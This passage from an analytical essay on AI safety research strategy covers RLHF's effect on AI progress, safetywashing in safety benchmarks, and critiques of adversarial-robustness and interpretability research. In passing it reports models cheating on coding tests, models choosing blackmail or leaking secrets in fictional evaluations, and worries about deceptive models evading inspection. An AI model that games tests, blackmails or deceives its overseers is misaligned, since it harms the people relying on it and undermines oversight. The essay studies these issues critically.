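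Christiano's estimate of his own effect was much smaller. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent while he was there, or a few days in total. This is consistent with the larger numbers, because it covers only his contribution, while they cover the release of ChatGPT. Nobody in the exchange estimated the effect of all RLHF research by safety-minded people, which would be the most useful number.

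### Was it worth it?

Suppose, with invented numbers, that RLHF gave safety researchers a benefit equal to two months of the whole field's work, and that the field loses a month of work for every month sooner that dangerous AI arrives. The net effect then depends on how much RLHF is assumed to have sped up dangerous AI. The last column shows the same calculation for someone who thinks the benefit was only half a month.

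| Dangerous AI arrives sooner by | Net effect if safety gained 2 months | Net effect if safety gained half a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 months | +1.9 months | +0.4 months |
| 0.5 months | +1.5 months | 0 |
| 1 month | +1 month | −0.5 months |
| 3 months | −1 month | −2.5 months |
| 6 months | −4 months | −5.5 months |

With a two-month benefit, the work looks good across Christiano's estimated speedup of one to four weeks. On Habryka's estimate of 8 to 16 weeks, it roughly breaks even at the low end and looks worse as the speedup grows. But if only half of that speedup is attributed to RLHF, as his minimum allows, the work roughly breaks even at worst. With a benefit of half a month, it looks bad on all of Habryka's numbers and could go either way on Christiano's. People who agree about how much RLHF sped up AI can therefore still disagree about whether the work was a mistake.

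The value of a lost month is also uncertain. Christiano argued that moving a public awakening like ChatGPT's a week earlier wasn't a major harm, because people were doing so little work on reducing AI risk each week in 2018. This assumes that safety work grows when AI progress makes people pay attention, so speeding everything up removes a week from the beginning, when little safety work is being done. If safety work instead grows at its own pace, by training people and building institutions, the lost week comes from the end, when the field is largest and has the most realistic systems to study. If those later months are worth twice as much, the break-even point in the middle column falls from two months to one.

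One commenter argued to Christiano that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, his work made no difference to safety, and if they wouldn't have, he was responsible for the harm. Christiano answered that doing things sooner matters, and that most science works this way. He is correct, but this applies to the harm as well as the benefit. If someone else would have built RLHF a year later, safety researchers gained a year's head start on the harder methods, and the companies gained, and clearly used, a year's head start on the product.

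It is much less clear whether safety researchers used theirs. Ngo knows of only two attempts at OpenAI to do more principled research on scalable oversight after RLHF, and says neither went very far. He credits debate, but not its rivals, with producing some substantive theory. Some supporters had also hoped that RLHF would move AI companies away from training on automated rewards, which are easy to game. But the models that cheated on coding tests in early 2025 had gone through heavy reinforcement learning, so any such shift didn't last.

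RLHF may have harmed safety in ways besides speeding up chatbots. Some researchers worry that it hides problems by teaching a model not to do things that look bad, and the *Compendium* argues that it makes a model more goal-directed. Christiano replied that researchers can still study models without RLHF, and that RLHF makes it easier to create realistic examples of the failures that worry him, such as a model misleading the people who rate it. He thought that if superficial faults were left in place, companies would use another hack rather than find deeper solutions.

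Christiano doesn't revisit these estimates in his later writing, but in his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, published in September 2026, he puts the risk of permanently losing control of AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He says that companies train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, and that recent incidents show that the danger of such agents undermining human control is more than theoretical. In 2023 he had called it an open empirical question whether deceptive AI would emerge despite simple countermeasures. His concern now is with reinforcement learning in general, so it would be unfair to read this as an admission about RLHF. But if the danger is this close, weeks lost earlier matter more.

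In the comments on that statement, Christiano also confirmed that he had signed OpenAI's standard agreement when he left. Commenters said that this included a promise not to disparage the company, though he disputes one account of what it meant in practice. He hadn't mentioned the agreement publicly before, so readers of his 2023 defence didn't know about it. That is a reason to read the defence with some caution, but he also wrote in 2023 that it was reasonable to think releasing ChatGPT was "a really destructive decision by OpenAI".

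Irving has been more direct about the tradeoff. When he explained why safety work at companies had made him uneasy, he wrote that he had hoped its benefits would outweigh the risks of speeding up AI.

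## Do safety benchmarks measure more than general capability?

Researchers can't test what would have happened in 2022 without RLHF, but they can test whether safety benchmarks measure anything besides general capability. People who believe the selection argument expect many don't. Critics call it safetywashing when someone presents a gain in general capability as progress on safety.

Scholl (2022) proposed the word "safetywashing" in a short LessWrong post of the same name, modelling it on greenwashing, which means making a company look kinder to the environment than it is. His example was a new AI company that planned to train models to operate every API, the interfaces through which programs control other software, and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". Scholl had read only the company's website, and guessed that the project did more harm than good. He had searched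 for the word before writing and found little, but one reader of the post remembered hearing it often among people who worked on AI ethics in 2018, mostly on Twitter and perhaps Slack. The reader gave no written example, so the date of Scholl's post is more certain.

Two years later, in *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues applied the word to benchmarks and tried to measure the problem. The paper's senior author, Dan Hendrycks, also co-wrote the X-Risk Sheet.

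### How the measurement works

Ren and colleagues ran the same four-step analysis on 26 chat models and 27 base models. Base models have learned to predict text but haven't had the further training that turns them into assistants.

1. Run every model on tests of general ability. Ren and colleagues used 12, including school mathematics and medical exam questions. Put the results in a table B, with a row for each model and a column for each test.
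2. Rescale each column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a test with widely spread scores doesn't dominate.
3. Find the first principal component, PC₁. This is the set of weights, one per test, that makes the models' weighted totals differ as much as possible. A model's total is its capability score: score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ.
4. Rank the models by capability score and again by their score on a safety benchmark, turned round where necessary so that higher always means safer. Then compute Spearman's rank correlation, ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. (This formula assumes no ties.) The result is 1 if the two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

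The table below uses five invented models, two exams and three safety tests. The last test counts how many questions about building weapons a model gets wrong.

| Model | Exam 1 | Exam 2 | Capability score | Truthfulness | Jailbreak resistance | Weapons questions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 30 | −2.0 | 35 | 70 | 72 |
| B | 50 | 60 | 0 | 48 | 45 | 66 |
| C | 60 | 40 | −0.5 | 50 | 60 | 61 |
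| D | 70 | 50 | 0.5 | 61 | 55 | 50 |
| E | 80 | 70 | 2.0 | 66 | 75 | 38 |
| Correlation with capability | | | | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.9 |

The exams have means of 60 and 50, and each has a standard deviation of about 14.1. Model D scores 10 points above average on exam 1, or +0.71 standard deviations, and average on exam 2, or 0. Because there are only two exams and their scores rise together, each gets a weight of about 0.71, so D's capability score is 0.71 × 0.71 + 0.71 × 0 = 0.5. The truthfulness ranking matches the capability ranking except that B and C swap places. Each of them differs by one rank (d = 1), so the Spearman correlation is ρ = 1 − (6 × 2)/(5 × 24) = 0.9.

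A single capability score, the main component of the models' test results, accounted for about 71% of the variation in those results among chat models and 78% among base models. It also ranked the base models in almost the same order as the computing power used to train them, with a correlation of 96.5%.

Ren and colleagues called correlations below 40% low and gave two others for comparison. American students' maths scores on the SAT and the ACT, two college entrance exams meant to test much the same thing, have a correlation of 81.5%. Pairs of capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% across the chat models. A safety benchmark that correlates with capability in that range is no more distinct from it than one capability benchmark is from another.

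### What they found

Around half of the safety benchmarks were highly correlated with capability. These are the main results for chat models.

| Safety area | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Preference alignment | MT-Bench: an AI model grades conversations | 79% |
| Preference alignment | Chatbot Arena: users choose between two anonymous models | 62% |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA: questions that invite common misconceptions | 81% |
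| Scalable oversight | GPQA: graduate-level science questions | 78% |
| Ethical knowledge | ETHICS: everyday moral judgments | 82% |
| Static adversarial robustness | ANLI: a fixed set of questions that fooled earlier models | 82% |
| Bias | Discrim-Eval: decisions about people from different groups | 33% |
| Bias | CrowS-Pairs: stereotyped sentences | 29% |
| Dynamic adversarial robustness | Three jailbreak attacks | −28% to −43% |
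| Sycophancy | Repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |
| Weaponisation | WMDP: hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity | −81% to −88% |

A high positive correlation means that more capable models do better on the test, so a developer can probably raise the score just by training a bigger model. A correlation near zero means that capability is a poor predictor of the score. A strong negative correlation means that the problem gets worse as models become more capable. For example, the more capable chat models were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. WMDP gives a model a higher score for knowing less that would help someone build a weapon, so the large negative correlation is almost built in, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. More capable models know more of this material, and a developer has to remove or block that knowledge to score well.

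Ren and colleagues class the correlation between jailbreak results and capability as low, but at −43% it isn't close to zero, and among base models it was between −62% and −79%. More capable base models therefore tended to be easier to push into harmful behaviour, and assistant training seems to have weakened that link.

Benchmarks in the same area could correlate with capability in opposite directions. BBQ, a test of social bias, has some questions that give enough information to answer and some ambiguous ones, where the right answer is that nobody can tell. Scores on the ambiguous questions had a correlation of −37% with capability, compared with 77% for the answerable ones. BBQ's creators included the answerable questions as a contrast, but Google DeepMind reported the score on them as a safety result for its Gemma models. The company could therefore report an improvement in safety when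 its models had mostly become better at reading.

The choice of formula can make a calibration benchmark track general capability. The Brier score, a standard measure of how good a model's probabilities are, is the sum of calibration error, which is zero for a perfectly calibrated model, and refinement, which is p(1 − p) for answers that are right with probability p. Lower scores are better. A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time scores 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, while one that is always 95% confident and right 95% of the time scores about 0.05. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second can look much better calibrated because it is more accurate. Correlation with accuracy on a broad knowledge test was 95.5% for the Brier score and 20% for calibration error alone.

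### From correlation to drift

These results matter for drift because they bear on counterfactual impact. If truthfulness scores rise whenever models get bigger, a team that spends a year raising them may achieve only what the next model would have achieved anyway. In the version published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Ren and colleagues concluded that safety research should prioritise metrics that aren't highly correlated with scale, so that researchers work on the flaws that will remain in future models and leave the rest to scaling.

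They also describe a case of drift in measurement. Early research on image corruption, which studies how classifiers cope with blur or noise, used a metric that controlled for a classifier's general accuracy. Later work dropped that control and used metrics more closely tied to capability, apparently without anyone deciding that the field should measure something else. But this is one example, and one of the researchers describing it co-invented the original metric.

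The biggest problem with the inference is that a correlation across models doesn't measure what a particular method adds. If a team found a training method that raised truthfulness by 15 points in each of the five invented models and left both exam scores unchanged, the gain would be purely in safety. But the models would rank the same, so the correlation would still be 0.9. Ren and colleagues accept this point for the Brier score, which can be a fair way to compare calibration methods on a single model.

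Their treatment of scalable oversight has the same weakness. A model's raw accuracy on GPQA measures capability, but oversight researchers can also use the questions to test whether a person who doesn't know the answer can reach it with help from a possibly misleading AI. The 78% correlation doesn't show whether a given form of help works. Ren and colleagues reply that many methods developed for oversight end up as ways to get better answers, and that researchers now use the term for work on improving mathematics performance. That is a fair complaint about how some people use the benchmark, but Ren and colleagues cite only two papers as examples of the change in usage.

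They also argue that a norm of holding the model constant won't last, because researchers face strong pressure to improve a popular metric by any means. The corruption example supports this argument, but it shows only that people could use a benchmark for safetywashing, not that a particular paper did. Showing that requires the paired test that Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend, which measures both safety and general ability. Chen and colleagues ran one, but only to guard against damage to general ability. To catch safetywashing, researchers would also have to look for gains.

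A low correlation with capability doesn't show that a safety benchmark is good, as Ren and colleagues say. A benchmark with random scores would have a correlation of about zero. Their measure of unethical behaviour in text games had a negative correlation, but its scores barely differed between models. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused their data to compare nine of the benchmarks that had looked resistant to safetywashing. Many had very low correlations with one another, and only the three jailbreak tests clearly agreed. So the benchmarks that don't measure capability don't appear to measure a common quality of safety, and a model that does well on one may do badly on another.

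Safety itself can also improve with capability. A model that doesn't understand what would hurt someone can't reliably avoid it, so a high score on ethical knowledge is worth having even if scaling alone produces it. Ren and colleagues would agree, but they would tell safety researchers to work on something else. This is good advice if scaling solves the problem before it becomes dangerous, but the correlation between safety scores and capability doesn't show when scaling will solve it. They also warn that overall risk can rise while such scores improve, because models gain hazardous knowledge too.

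The exact coefficients describe older models, all released in 2024 or earlier, and Ren and colleagues left closed models such as GPT-4o out of the main analysis. The sample was also small. With 26 models, a measured correlation of 30% is consistent with a true value anywhere from about −10% to 60%. Even that range assumes the models are independent, but eight of the 26 are different sizes of one model, Qwen1.5. The high correlations would still be high despite this uncertainty, but some of the low ones might not be low.

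### Later audits

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, September 2026) is the most thorough check so far. It tests 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety, and sorts the benchmarks by the concept each is supposed to measure, such as reasoning, privacy or bias. If the labels are accurate, two bias benchmarks should rank models in a similar order, and a bias benchmark and a reasoning benchmark should agree less. Desai and colleagues compared rankings on 48 of the benchmarks, after dropping eight because the models' scores were too close together or formatting had distorted the results.

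Capability benchmarks mostly ranked models similarly whatever their labels, which supports the idea of a single capability score. Safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked models differently. Rankings on ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability than to rankings on other benchmarks in the same group, but the direction varied, with more capable models doing worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. Desai and colleagues found much the same pattern in models released before and after October 2024, so Ren and colleagues' general conclusion has held up better than their particular numbers.

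Desai and colleagues then looked more closely at BBQ. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that the question can't be answered. A biased model might pick John, but so might a model that reasons badly. On average, BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). BBQ is often the only bias result companies report when they release a model.

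Refusal tests were a clear exception to the link between safety scores and general capability, so they measure something else. But models that were good at refusing harmful requests tended to be bad at answering harmless ones that look harmful. A developer can raise a model's score on one test by lowering it on the other, so a single refusal score is a poor guide to safety.

Some of the agreement between benchmarks comes from their format. In an analysis by Desai and colleagues, sharing a format, such as multiple choice or grading by an AI judge, predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as sharing a concept did. They caution that safety may have many sides, in which case we'd expect even good tests to agree only weakly. They also didn't separate out general ability before comparing benchmarks, and they assigned many of the labels themselves.

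In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined four benchmarks for AI agents, which use tools and take actions. They are independent researchers and ran each of up to 22 models only once per benchmark, so their results are less certain, but one follows from simple arithmetic. On R-Judge, a model labels records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. The main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. About 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" catches all of them and is right 52.7% of the time, which gives an F1 of 2 × 0.527 / 1.527 = 0.69. Five of the 21 models tested scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

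The link with capability also depended on the metric. Across 20 models, F1 had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but the share of harmless records correctly called harmless had a correlation of only 0.16. The latter correlation had been 0.85 when Wang and colleagues had tested only nine models. They also thought they had found a trade-off between two of the benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but it disappeared when they had 18. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of 0.5 or stronger, positive or negative.

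AgentHarm, another of the four, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails counts as safe. Llama-3.1-8B got the highest safety score and was among the weakest models on GPQA, so its score may partly reflect incompetence. This is the reverse of safetywashing, since a developer could lower a model's safety score by making it more capable without making it more willing to do harm.

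Wang and colleagues also have the best evidence that safety scores can reflect choices made by developers. They put models in fictional situations where blackmail or leaking secrets would serve the model's goal. One Mistral model did one of these in 85% of its decisions, and OpenAI's o3-mini did so in 1%. After they adjusted for scores on MMLU and GPQA, the developer still accounted for roughly a third of the variation in models' ranks on this test, and more than half on a jailbreak test. They tested only a few models from each developer, and knowledge tests may miss skills that matter for agents. But if safety benchmarks measured only general capability, models with similar capability scores shouldn't differ so much by developer.

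Other critics focus less on capability than on whether the tests resemble the danger. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and recommended methods from engineering, such as established principles of risk management and better estimates of probability. In a talk, *The Streetlight Effect in AI Safety Assessments*, a philosopher argued that what a chatbot says it would do in a hypothetical situation is a poor guide to what an agent built on the same model will do with tools and real options. A benchmark can therefore measure something quite separate from capability and still produce scores that don't reflect the risk.

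### Safety as whatever scaling doesn't fix

Ren and colleagues propose defining AI safety, within machine-learning research, as a set of goals that are "empirically separable from generic capabilities advancements". This answers people like Marks, who doubt that anyone can separate safety research from capabilities research. Researchers can test whether truthfulness research is really capabilities research by checking how closely models' scores on truthfulness benchmarks correlate with their general capability, instead of arguing about it.

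A definition of this kind is unstable because what counts as safety depends on which models you test and which metric you choose. One of the R-Judge measures looked like a capability test with nine models but like a safety test with 20. What counts can also change because safety research succeeds. If someone finds a robustness method that works better on bigger models, and every company adopts it, robustness will become correlated with capability and no longer count as safety. Ren and colleagues welcome this, since they think researchers should then move on to other problems. But that makes their proposal more a reasonable rule for choosing what to work on next than an account of what safety is.

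The more damaging objection is that a property can be separable from capability but have little to do with catastrophe. Bias is separable, while scalable oversight, which many researchers think is essential for controlling very capable AI, is not. Someone who chose projects only by their correlation with capability would put bias work first. Choosing better requires a theory of impact that explains how each property affects the risk.

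Ren and colleagues are suspicious of that kind of explanation. They say that intuitive arguments predict the correlations poorly, and that alignment theory, by which they mean long chains of verbal reasoning about what will make AI safe, is counterproductive as a guide to machine-learning research. To illustrate this, they list plausible arguments for and against working on most areas, under headings that call the arguments dubious. But Hendrycks wrote those lists himself, and the paper doesn't report asking alignment theorists to forecast any of the correlations. The lists show that people can argue either way, much as Ngo says about forecasts of impact, but not that careful researchers would have guessed wrong.

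The proposal also can't settle whose idea of safety counts. A commenter on *Beware safety washing*, a forum post, described a researcher who finds the arguments for extinction risk flimsy and works on harms from existing systems, such as sexism or faulty medical diagnosis. By Ren and colleagues' definition, that researcher and one who studies AI takeover could both be doing safety research, if their benchmarks are separable from capability. This may be a good way for a broad field to share a name, but the whole field could then move from studying takeover to studying sexism without the correlations showing it.

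## How available benchmarks steer interpretability and robustness research

Researchers can also go wrong with a benchmark that measures something quite separate from general capability. For example, a researcher with a new idea for making image classifiers harder to fool can download a standard set of pictures, run shared code over a weekend, and report a number that reviewers can compare with dozens of earlier ones. To find out whether a powerful AI would exploit the flaws in its objective, she would have to invent a test and then persuade reviewers that it was meaningful. A benchmark makes progress easy to achieve, see and publish, so researchers are drawn to it whether or not its score reflects the problem they started with.

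This differs a little from Wentworth's streetlight effect, in which people pick problems because they are easy. A benchmark makes a problem easy to score, but the problem may still be very hard to solve.

### Small changes to images

Around 2013, Szegedy and colleagues found that they could take a photo that a leading classifier labelled correctly, change its pixels so slightly that a person would typically see no difference, and get a wrong label. This was surprising because it suggested that the networks don't process pictures the way people do, and a large research area grew from it.

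Most researchers in the area adopted a simple limit on how much the picture could change. Computers usually store a pixel's brightness as a number from 0 to 255, and one common version of the limit allows each number to change by at most 8, or about 3% of the range. If x is the picture and δ is the change, then |δᵢ| ≤ 8 for every pixel i. The classifier is robust on x if it labels x + δ correctly for every δ within the limit, and its robust accuracy is the share of test pictures on which it is robust.

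The limit was convenient for researchers. The permitted changes were too small to alter what a picture showed, so nobody had to relabel it. Every team assumed the same attacker, so they could compare scores. Computers could search for the worst permitted change, and did so better than people. For some classifiers, researchers could even certify that no permitted change would cause an error.

But the limit is a poor measure of what people notice. If you shift a photo of a zebra one pixel to the left, nobody will see the difference, but some pixel values will change by 200 or more where black stripes meet white ones. A classifier could have perfect robust accuracy and still misclassify the shifted photo.

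The score also depends on how hard the testers looked for failures, because nobody can try every permitted change to a picture. If a team finds failures on 40 out of 100 pictures, it can report a robust accuracy of 60%. A more determined team might find failures on 75, so the real figure would be at most 25%. People who test their own defence have little incentive to search that hard.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, asked who the attacker was supposed to be. They cited 70 papers that treated robustness to restricted changes as a form of security, and argued that such papers mostly studied "toy games" unconnected to any specific security concern. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, had written some of the early work on the subject, so the criticism came partly from inside the field.

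Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that real attackers rarely care whether a change is small. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to get past copy-detection software, but his viewers are on his side and will put up with a visibly altered picture. Other attackers don't start from somebody else's picture, and only need to submit something that looks normal, or that still does its job, as malware must. The researchers arranged these cases on a scale, from an attacker who must make an undetectable change to a picture he didn't choose, to an attacker who can submit anything he likes.

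Gilmer and colleagues then proposed that anyone who studies a particular kind of attacker for the sake of security should give at least one convincing example of a situation where that attacker would exist. This is close to asking for the first steps of a theory of impact. The rule is harder to follow than it sounds. They admitted that one of their own examples, a hidden command to a voice assistant, only worked if they assumed that the device wouldn't confirm the command aloud and that somebody nearby was listening.

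There are good reasons to test classifiers on bounded changes. A classifier that fails on tiny changes will also fail against an attacker who can make both tiny and larger ones, so passing the test is necessary for security, though not sufficient. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives another reason, unrelated to attackers. Classifiers that beat people on ordinary pictures can do no better than random guessing on altered ones, so robustness shows a kind of progress that ordinary accuracy misses. Gilmer and colleagues exempted papers with motives like this from their criticism. The charge of drift therefore applies to papers that promised security and studied something else. It may also apply to work that people justify by its eventual use in aligning AI, since, as Hendrycks and Mazeika conceded, nobody knows which distance would matter for an AI's objectives.

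### What a decade of robustness papers achieved

In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) say that despite a decade of considerable effort, even simple problems such as robustness to small bounded changes to an input "remain largely unsolved to this day", and that many teams still don't test their defences rigorously. Two of them, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, have spent years testing other people's defences.

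Meanwhile the field has moved on to large language models (LLMs), and Rando and colleagues argue that the new problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate. The table compares the old problem with the most familiar new one, stopping a chatbot from giving harmful answers.

| | Small changes to images | Harmful answers from chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a failure | The classifier gives the wrong label | Somebody, often another AI model, judges the answer harmful |
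| What the attacker may do | Change each pixel by a small amount | Write anything, and in some studies alter the model itself |
| Who finds the worst cases | Mostly automated search | Often human experts |
| What a defence might damage | Accuracy on a fixed test set | Usefulness on an open-ended range of tasks |
| Whether others can repeat the test | Usually, because they know the model and its training | Often not, because companies change their models without saying so |

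The 8-step limit on changes to images has no natural equivalent for chatbots. Image researchers needed a limit because the right label depends on the picture, and swapping a cat for a dog doesn't show that a classifier has failed. A chatbot should never give certain answers, whatever the user types, so attackers may use any input. Teams comparing chatbot defences therefore have no similar limit to hold the attacker constant.

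Many AI judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. A developer who screens a chatbot's answers with a filter similar to the judge can get a nearly perfect score, since both will miss the same things. Researchers also have to measure how useful a chatbot still is with its defences in place, which is partly subjective.

Rando and colleagues conclude that another decade of work may be failing to produce meaningful progress. This claim is more cautious than their title, and they base it on case studies rather than a count of defences that held up or failed. If they are right, the streetlight story doesn't fit the history very well. Researchers worked for years on bounded robustness, which was easy to score but turned out to be very hard to solve, and they know it was hard because the scoring was clear. Attackers who can type anything into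 a chatbot are much more realistic than the ones Gilmer and colleagues criticised. The field has moved towards a problem that matters more, but it has lost much of its ability to tell whether it is making progress.

### Segerie's case against interpretability

Interpretability had the opposite problem. For years it had few agreed benchmarks but many stated theories of impact. In *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability* (2023), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie gave the most attention to two of the theories on Neel Nanda's list.

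Nanda suggested that interpretability could help people predict future AI systems, much as scientific laws let people predict things they haven't seen. His example was induction heads, components that let a language model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. They form suddenly during training, which shows that models can gain abilities suddenly. Segerie replied that researchers can learn this without looking inside the model, by asking it to copy a random sequence at various stages of training and seeing that it fails for a while and then succeeds. Interpretability adds only that induction heads appear at the same time.

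He thought this was typical, because interpretability researchers mostly explain phenomena that others have already found by observing models' behaviour. The image generator DALL-E 2 couldn't spell words in its pictures, but two months later another model, Imagen, could. Reading recent conference papers would have been a better way to predict that improvement.

The other theory was that interpretability could catch a deceptive model, and Nanda thought examining random parts of the model might be enough. Segerie couldn't see how. Researchers had by then worked out how GPT-2 decides which person's name should come next in a certain kind of sentence, but he didn't see how that would lead to detecting deception. He cited alignment researcher Evan Hubinger's list of eight levels of interpretability, of which only levels seven and eight offer any way to combat deception, and put the field at level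 two.

A deceptive model may also not be thinking about deception when someone inspects it. Hubinger compared this to a cleaning robot in a factory, which has no reason to plan for being lost in a jungle. A model that has never had a chance to seize power may have no plan to do so, but still do it when the chance comes. Segerie expected that if DeepMind ever announced it had found deception in a language model, it would probably have found it by ordinary prompting. He preferred models that reason in plain English, which people can monitor.

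He also criticised the hope of listing every feature (every concept a model represents internally) and checking the list for dangerous ones. If a feature responds to pictures of guns, the model may be dangerous, or it may just be good at recognising guns. Danger usually comes from the way many harmless parts work together.

Segerie had evidence that interpretability was attracting a disproportionate number of people. At the end of the ARENA training programme in June 2023, 14 of the 16 research projects were on interpretability, and one organisation's interpretability hackathons drew about three times as many people as its other technical hackathons. The person who ran that round of ARENA replied that the projects were meant to teach engineering, and that students chose interpretability partly because they had spent a lot of time around people doing it.

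### Ngo's reply

Richard Ngo strongly disagreed with Segerie's way of judging research. He said that breakthroughs create possibilities that people can hardly imagine beforehand. Nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before knowing what it was, and Galileo would have struggled to explain the practical value of astronomy. Ngo thought interpretability was the best bet for understanding how deep learning works, and that this was reason enough to pursue it. He thought alignment researchers too often reason backwards from the outcome they want, and too seldom forwards from questions where they can get useful feedback from the world. He agreed, however, that too many junior researchers were choosing interpretability.

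Segerie answered that this argument would justify almost any research. He is right that it can't distinguish the next electricity from research that will lead nowhere, and we remember Galileo partly because his subject turned out to be important. But Segerie's case often amounts to saying that he can't see how a use would arise, and Ngo pointed out that nobody sees how until somebody invents the technique. Neither could settle much without evidence from interpretability itself.

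A DeepMind researcher who replied to Segerie was keen on applying interpretability to practical tasks, even where other methods might do better, because the task "keeps you honest", in that someone who doesn't really understand what is going on will fail. Segerie later reviewed his own essay and said that some of its claims had turned out to be wrong, and that he was now more hopeful about the field, mainly because of sparse autoencoders.

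### Why sparse autoencoders spread

A language model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders were supposed to untangle them. At any point in its processing, the model's internal activity is a long list of numbers, x. The autoencoder has a much larger set of units, called latents, perhaps 131,000 of them, and it tries to rebuild x from only a few of the latents at a time. In one common version, training minimises

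‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active latents),

where x̂ is the rebuilt list. The squared term punishes inaccurate rebuilding, and the other term punishes using many latents. The researcher chooses λ to balance the two. If all goes well, each latent comes to stand for one thing that a person can name.

This looked like a way to read any part of any model without deciding beforehand what to look for. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a popular history, describes an early success in which a small model with 512 neurons turned out to have a feature for God. It says that tens of millions of dollars went into the field, but that by 2024–2025 everybody was confused again.

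Nobody has a list of the true concepts inside a language model, so researchers couldn't check whether an autoencoder had found the right ones. Instead, they measured how accurately it rebuilt the model's activity for a given number of active latents. They could plot this as a curve for each design, and several designs competed on this measure, with a better curve being a clear advance. But a lower error is hard to interpret when it isn't zero. In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda and his colleagues ask what error people need, and how they could use that number to learn what the autoencoder can do.

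*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows that an autoencoder can score fairly well on reconstruction without finding the features that make up the data. The researchers trained four leading designs on artificial data made from features they had chosen. Three of the designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but found only 7–9% of the true features. Real models may differ from the artificial data.

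Another popular score measured whether people could understand the latents. An AI model reads examples of text that activate a latent and writes an explanation, then uses the explanation to predict how strongly new text will activate it. The closer the prediction, the higher the score, and researchers averaged the score across latents. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind described how a useless autoencoder could do well on this average. For example, 130,000 of its 131,000 latents might each respond to one particular pair of words and score a perfect 1. The other 1,000 might account for 95% of all activations but score 0 because nobody can explain them. The average would be 0.99, but weighting each latent by how often it is active would lower the score to 0.05. Smith and colleagues recommended reporting the weighted score too.

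### DeepMind's test

Both scores measure properties of the autoencoder itself. In work published in March 2025, Smith and colleagues asked whether autoencoders would help detect harmful intent in user prompts, a task that could be attempted by any method. The prompts included disguised harmful requests and innocent ones that looked harmful.

Smith and colleagues compared the autoencoders with linear probes, which are simple classifiers of a model's internal activity. They expected the probes to do better on data similar to the training data. But a probe can learn accidental patterns in its training examples, and the researchers thought a detector built from a few meaningful latents would be less likely to do so and would therefore do better on unfamiliar data. They trained on about 4,000 prompts and tested on 3,850 others from different sources, with disguises that weren't in the training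 prompts.

The team scored the detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on unfamiliar data, which left almost no room for improvement. A detector built on the best single latent did much worse and couldn't fit its own training examples. Retraining the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half of the gap. Detectors that combined more latents, up to about 20, were nearly perfect on familiar data but distinctly worse on unfamiliar data, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

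This was partly because the autoencoders discard information. A linear probe scored 0.0018 lower on familiar data and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar data when it used the reconstructed activity instead of the original. A researcher who checked only familiar data would have thought the loss was negligible.

The autoencoders did help in one way. An early version of the harmless set contained questions, while the harmful set was all instructions, and a latent that responded to question marks revealed this difference. Smith and colleagues cleaned the data before the comparison, so the linear probes benefited too, which makes the comparison a little unfair to the autoencoders. But Kantamneni and Engels (2025) could find similar accidental patterns with simpler tools.

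Kantamneni, Engels and several colleagues had run a broader comparison, covering situations in which sparse autoencoders (SAEs) should have had an advantage, such as scarce or mislabelled data. They found no consistent advantage. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they say that they had wanted SAEs to do better and that promising results fooled them at first, although the improvement disappeared each time they tried hard to find a good alternative method.

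Smith and colleagues said their one bad result on one task wasn't enough to make them change direction. Harmful intent may be too fuzzy for a small set of concepts to capture, and they were no longer sure that even a perfect autoencoder should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. But other teams had found disappointing results on removing knowledge from models and on steering their behaviour, and the successes mostly came from narrow or contrived tasks. Smith and colleagues thought a big step forward for interpretability would have produced convincing wins by then. They stopped prioritising basic research on autoencoders, though they kept using them to explore data and strange behaviour, and guessed that the field had invested too much in them. They wanted future work to spend much less effort on improving the rebuilding score.

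The result only partly supports Segerie's rule that people can usually get what they want more easily without interpretability, because a linear probe, though much simpler than an autoencoder, also reads the model's internal activity.

### The pragmatic programme

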